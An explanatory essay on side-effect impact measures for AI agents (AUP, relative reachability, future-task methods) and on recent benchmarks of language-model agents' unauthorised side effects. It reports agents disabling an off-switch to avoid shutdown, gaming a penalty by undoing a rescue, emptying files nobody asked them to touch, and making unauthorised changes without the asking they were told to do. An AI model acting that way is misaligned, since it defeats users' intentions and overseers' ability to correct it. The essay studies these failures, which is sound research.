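Leaving out the past does no harm in this formula, because scoring begins where the two futures diverge. Scoring from the first step would only multiply each difference by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. By contrast, the version of AUP that plans ahead assumes that the agent does nothing after the action until step nine, and compares attainable values at that step. The comparison therefore omits rewards that the agent collects in between, like the coins in the robot's box.

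The researchers used five worlds, with a reward of 1 for the task and a hidden deduction of 2 for the side effect. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They also tested variants that changed one part of the design. "Yes" means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

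| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without planning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
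| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Penalising only losses doesn't deter an agent from disabling its off-switch, because the agent loses nothing by avoiding shutdown. The version without planning also fails, because it looks only one step ahead. If the agent waits for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so it seems to lose almost nothing by waiting. By the paper's calculation, with a discount factor of 0.996, looking only one step ahead reduces the penalty for disabling the switch from 250 to 1.

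The off-switch world also shows how designers can put information about the past into the state. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, but it can't observe how many steps have passed. The researchers added a light that turns yellow one step before shutdown. Like the counter for "exactly once", the light shows the agent a fact that it would otherwise have to get from its history.

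Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random rewards, but just five were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. This fits Turner's explanation that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. However, the result covers only goals that depend on states the agent can see.

### SafeLife

The next tests used much larger worlds in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded the agent for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and counted disturbance to green patterns as a side effect. The agent's reward didn't depend on green cells.

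Assigning a random number to each state was no longer practical, because SafeLife has billions of states. Instead, the agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. It depends only on what the agent sees at that moment.

The table compares AUP with an agent trained in the same way but without a penalty.

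| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |

Using more auxiliary rewards didn't help. In the easy building task, agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one, which surprised the researchers. A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighting of the pixels, roughly halved the side effects in the last task but made little difference in the others. So an arbitrary goal can be enough to reduce side effects, but the result depends on which goal is used and whether the agent can learn to predict its value.

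Turner and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested AUP where the agent can observe only part of the state. That is the situation in Filan's Go game. Good results in SafeLife therefore don't answer Filan's objection, because in those tests the agent could learn nothing about the state from past observations that it couldn't already see.

### Which states the agent can still reach

AUP's main rival asked a simpler question about the state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how many states an agent's action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps it needs. If s is the agent's present state and s′ is a *baseline* state used for comparison, the penalty is

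(1/n) · Σ(y) max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where the sum covers all n states. Only losses count. Under certain conditions, this is a special case of attainable utility, with one auxiliary goal for each state that the agent might want to reach.

An older method checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so if an agent has to break one vase, breaking the rest adds no penalty. Suppose a room holds three vases that the agent can break but not mend. Ignoring the agent's position and travel time, there are eight arrangements of intact and broken vases, all reachable at first. After the agent breaks one vase, four remain reachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, while the older penalty is 1 in all three cases.

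Relative reachability works only because a state leaves out most of the past. If states were whole histories, an agent that had just acted could never reach a history in which it did nothing at that step. Those are the only histories the baseline could reach, so the penalty is the same whether the agent waved an arm or burned down the house. A fixed penalty for acting also appears in AUP over all computable functions, but here it is the entire penalty.

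A designer who wants the measure to depend on particular facts about the past has to add only those facts to the state. If the state records who is playing Go, replacing Rohin makes every state in which he is playing unreachable. If the state includes a count of jumping jacks, each jumping jack makes all states with a lower count unreachable, so the measure penalizes the agent for exercising.

### The past in the baseline

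Even if the goals depend only on the present state, an impact measure still needs something to compare that state with. The ablation table shows three choices: the state in which the agent started, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted, and the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. AUP uses the third, which treats everything before the latest action as given.

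*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this goes wrong. An agent has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The only auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken.

Opening the door incurs an AUP penalty of 1, because the vase is predicted to break if the agent then does nothing. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it saves the vase and so changes the attainable value from 0 to 1, which adds another penalty of 1. The total is 1 if the agent lets the vase break and 2 if it saves it. With a measure that penalised only losses, the total would be 1 either way, so the agent would still have no reason to close the door. If the penalty were instead measured against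 never having acted, it would be 0 with the door closed and 1 with the vase broken, as we want.

But comparing with never having acted has its own fault, as the example of the vase on the conveyor belt shows. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect and is penalized. The agent can remove the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

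In both examples the agent considers undoing something it did earlier. It should close the door, which it opened only to get out, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase, which was its task. The present state doesn't show which action was a means and which was the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest leaving this to the main reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back. This works without any record of the rescue, but the designer has to describe the finished task as a lasting state.

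### A task that starts later

Krakovna and colleagues also gave a reason for auxiliary goals to ignore the past. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same surroundings. If the robot breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore modelled the agent's present task as the first of two. The second task is unknown and starts from the state the first one leaves behind.

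This makes Turner's alien much less strange, because the newcomer with a fresh goal is just the next person to give the robot a job. If that person asks for five jumping jacks, the robot has to do five, however many it did yesterday. Not counting past actions is then no longer just a convention, because no part of the second task came before the request.

In their method, each possible second task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. A state n steps away is worth γⁿ, and the agent receives a bonus for the average of these values. On its own, the bonus would encourage the agent to meddle. In a restaurant that serves sushi on a conveyor belt, the second task might involve the sushi, so the agent would take it off the belt before a customer could eat it.

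The researchers prevented this by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both could have finished it. With γ = 0.9, if the real agent is three steps from a goal and the reference agent is five, the credit is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, the reference agent can't finish any task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

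In three small worlds with vases, boxes and coins, an agent that computed the bonus exactly caused no side effects, and in a fourth it did not interfere with the sushi. An agent that estimated the bonus with a neural network was less reliable. In a world with three boxes and three coins, it caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

### When the true task arrives later

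*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turned the idea into a game between a person and an AI assistant. The person knows the true reward function, while the assistant knows only how likely each possible reward function is. The person reveals the true one at a random step t, and the assistant has to decide what to do until then.

Let R̄(s) be the average reward for state s across all the possible reward functions, and let V(s) be the average of the best total the assistant could achieve from s once it knew the right one. Apart from a constant factor, the assistant's expected score is the expected value of

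R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ · V(sₜ)

The last term measures ability in the way Turner wanted in 2018, since it counts only what the assistant can do from step t onward. But it is part of a sum over the whole history. The earlier terms cover the steps before the revelation, and the true reward function applies to those steps as much as to the later ones.

If there is a fixed probability p of the revelation at each step, the best the assistant can do is to maximise a single reward for each state,

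(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the assistant can settle in either of two rooms. One has an average reward of 0.6 but no way out, so V is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The other has an average reward of 0.5 and several exits, and V is 8. If the assistant expects to wait about a hundred steps (p = 0.01), the closed room scores 0.654 and the open one 0.575, so it should take the closed room. If it expects to wait about ten (p = 0.1), the scores are 1.14 and 1.25, and it should keep its options open.

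The researchers then used the game to grade AUP by training one agent with the penalty and one without, and revealing a true reward at step 10. With 1,000 random true rewards, AUP scored higher for 780 of them in the crate world, but for only 493 in the world with the person. The researchers didn't know why the second result was so much weaker. When the true reward was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP won by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. When they reversed that reward, AUP lost by only 2 and 20 points, because it had kept the ability to do either.

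This gives a justification for AUP's general aim but not for its exact formula, which Turner and colleagues didn't derive as a solution to the game. The game also rewards an assistant for gaining power, which AUP penalises. The paper warns that such an assistant might stop people from correcting it.

The past doesn't matter in this game because of two assumptions: the true reward depends only on the current state, and the assistant always sees that state. Without the first assumption, the true goal could turn out to be doing X exactly once, and any X done before the goal was revealed would have to count. A reward over states could handle this only if the state included a count of how many times X had been done. Without the second assumption, the problem is closer to Filan's.

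### Later tasks and earlier evidence

A task can depend on evidence from before it started. Suppose a robot that can't taste fills two identical jars on Monday, one with sugar and one with salt, and on Tuesday somebody asks it to sweeten a cake. Its actions on Monday shouldn't count for or against it, but it can only tell which jar holds the sugar by remembering them.

When the state is hidden, the attainable value of a later task i after a past g is

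max(π) Σ(s) P(s | g) · Vᵢ(s, π)

Here P(s | g) is the probability of state s given everything the robot has done and seen, and Vᵢ(s, π) is the expected score if it follows plan π from s. If the robot remembers Monday, it picks the right jar and the value is 1. If it doesn't, the two jars are equally likely to hold the sugar and the value is 0.5.

As in the Go game, judging the result requires the same history, because spoonfuls from the two jars look alike. The future-tasks method avoids this requirement because each task starts from a state that the agent knows completely, and that state would include the contents of both jars.

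The example also raises the question of whose ability the measure should preserve. The robot can still sweeten a cake as well as before, so a penalty based on its own attainable value is 0. But the owner didn't see what the robot did on Monday and now has to guess. The robot's ability is a poor proxy for the owner's here because the robot's history contains something that the owner's doesn't. A better measure of the owner's ability would have to depend on what the owner has seen.

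### Turner's argument against world state

After testing AUP with goals over states, Turner argued in 2019 that an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, and that impact should not be *defined* in terms of the state of the world. Jumbling stars that nobody will ever be able to reach would change the world enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. Losing one's keys or failing an important exam can matter a great deal, even though it changes very little physically.

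Turner also proposed a thought experiment in which you receive a $20,000 bonus twice, first with no idea what anything is made of and then with your normal knowledge of physics. Turner predicted that the bonus would feel equally important both times. If our sense of impact measured differences between detailed descriptions of the world, it should change when the descriptions do. Turner recalled from experience that this sense does become confused when people start to doubt whether anything has value, as we would expect if impact concerns our goals.

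These are arguments from intuition, and someone could reply that people weigh changes in the world by how much they care about them. Turner answered that this is a more complicated version of the same theory, because how much people care still determines the impact. Turner also accepted that something physical has to change for an event to have an impact, and that a description of the world must be rich enough to express what a person cares about.

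The experiments are consistent with this argument, even though their auxiliary goals are functions of states. AUP uses states to define each goal, then measures the change in how well the agent can achieve it rather than the distance between states. An agent that moves a box and can easily move it back has changed the state but hardly any attainable values.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also trained a SafeLife agent with a penalty for each cell that differed from its initial value, which allows a direct comparison with AUP. In two of the tasks where nothing changed on its own, this agent disturbed fewer green cells than AUP but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered around and usually earned nothing. Penalising every change works if the environment doesn't change on its own and the task requires few changes.

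However, the researchers graded side effects by comparing states, measuring the distance between the green patterns at the end and the patterns that would have existed without the agent. This is reasonable in a game whose designers have decided that green cells stand for things people care about. But an agent that wiped out a pattern and rebuilt it before the end would get a perfect score, and most people would object if the pattern stood for a family of birds or an original painting. Turner's condition is that the description must be able to express what people care about. In these cases, the description would need some record of where things came from, which a snapshot of the board doesn't include.

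### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to measure the side effects that language-model agents cause during ordinary work. Most check whether the agent did something it shouldn't have rather than measure attainable utility, so they must decide which part of the agent's history to examine.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores the final state. Agents carry out programming tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer system. When an agent finishes, one fixed test checks whether it did the task and another checks for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent has to append a second file to a first, using a script that won't add the same text again if somebody reruns it. One agent prevented the duplication by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change.

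The agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. These figures don't measure how often such harm occurs in normal use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which other agents had succeeded while causing the harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the sequence of actions instead. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers list the changes the user authorised. A program then searches the record of the run and reports every successful change that isn't on the list. It separately replays the changes to check whether the final state satisfies the request.

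Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email about a plan when there are two with the same subject. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, but made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to 4.1%.

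Forwarding the email could be fine if the user had first confirmed which one to send. That exchange would make the action authorised, but the action and the resulting mailbox would be the same without it. A score based only on the final state or the last action would therefore be the same in both cases.

Even the check of every change omits the order of the changes and how often each occurred, because it collects them into a set.

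| What the agent does besides its task | Test that looks only at the final calendar and mailbox | Check of every change against the authorised set |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels another meeting | can detect it | detects it |
| Cancels another meeting, then restores it exactly | doesn't detect it | detects it |
| Sends the requested reply twice | detects it if the test counts replies | doesn't detect it |

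The last row applies Shah's "exactly once" case to an office. The user authorised one reply, but a set containing that reply is the same whether the agent sent it once or twice. The replay might still reveal the duplicate if the designers made the number of replies part of the goal.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) comes closest to Filan's argument. It contains sequences of office actions in which the last action looks harmless by itself and is risky only because of the state the earlier ones produced. A monitor therefore has to reconstruct that state before it can judge the last action. Since the sequences were written to have this property, the benchmark can't show how common such cases are.

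Whether anyone can undo the damage also matters, as it does for AUP. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measures the damage that agents cause across nine database systems, varying conditions such as permissions and recovery. It also compares the agent's own report with the measured damage. A deleted table takes an hour to restore from a working backup but may be gone for good without one, and the two databases can look identical immediately after the deletion.

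*VeriHarm-Bench* and *Task Success Is Not Enough* both require someone to list, for each task, what counts as harm or what the user has allowed. AUP needs no such lists, but it misses the first opened letter, which a list can count as a breach. Each list covers only one task, though. If a user told the agent last week never to contact a certain client, the check can enforce this only if the designers put the instruction into the task's starting state or its list of authorised changes.
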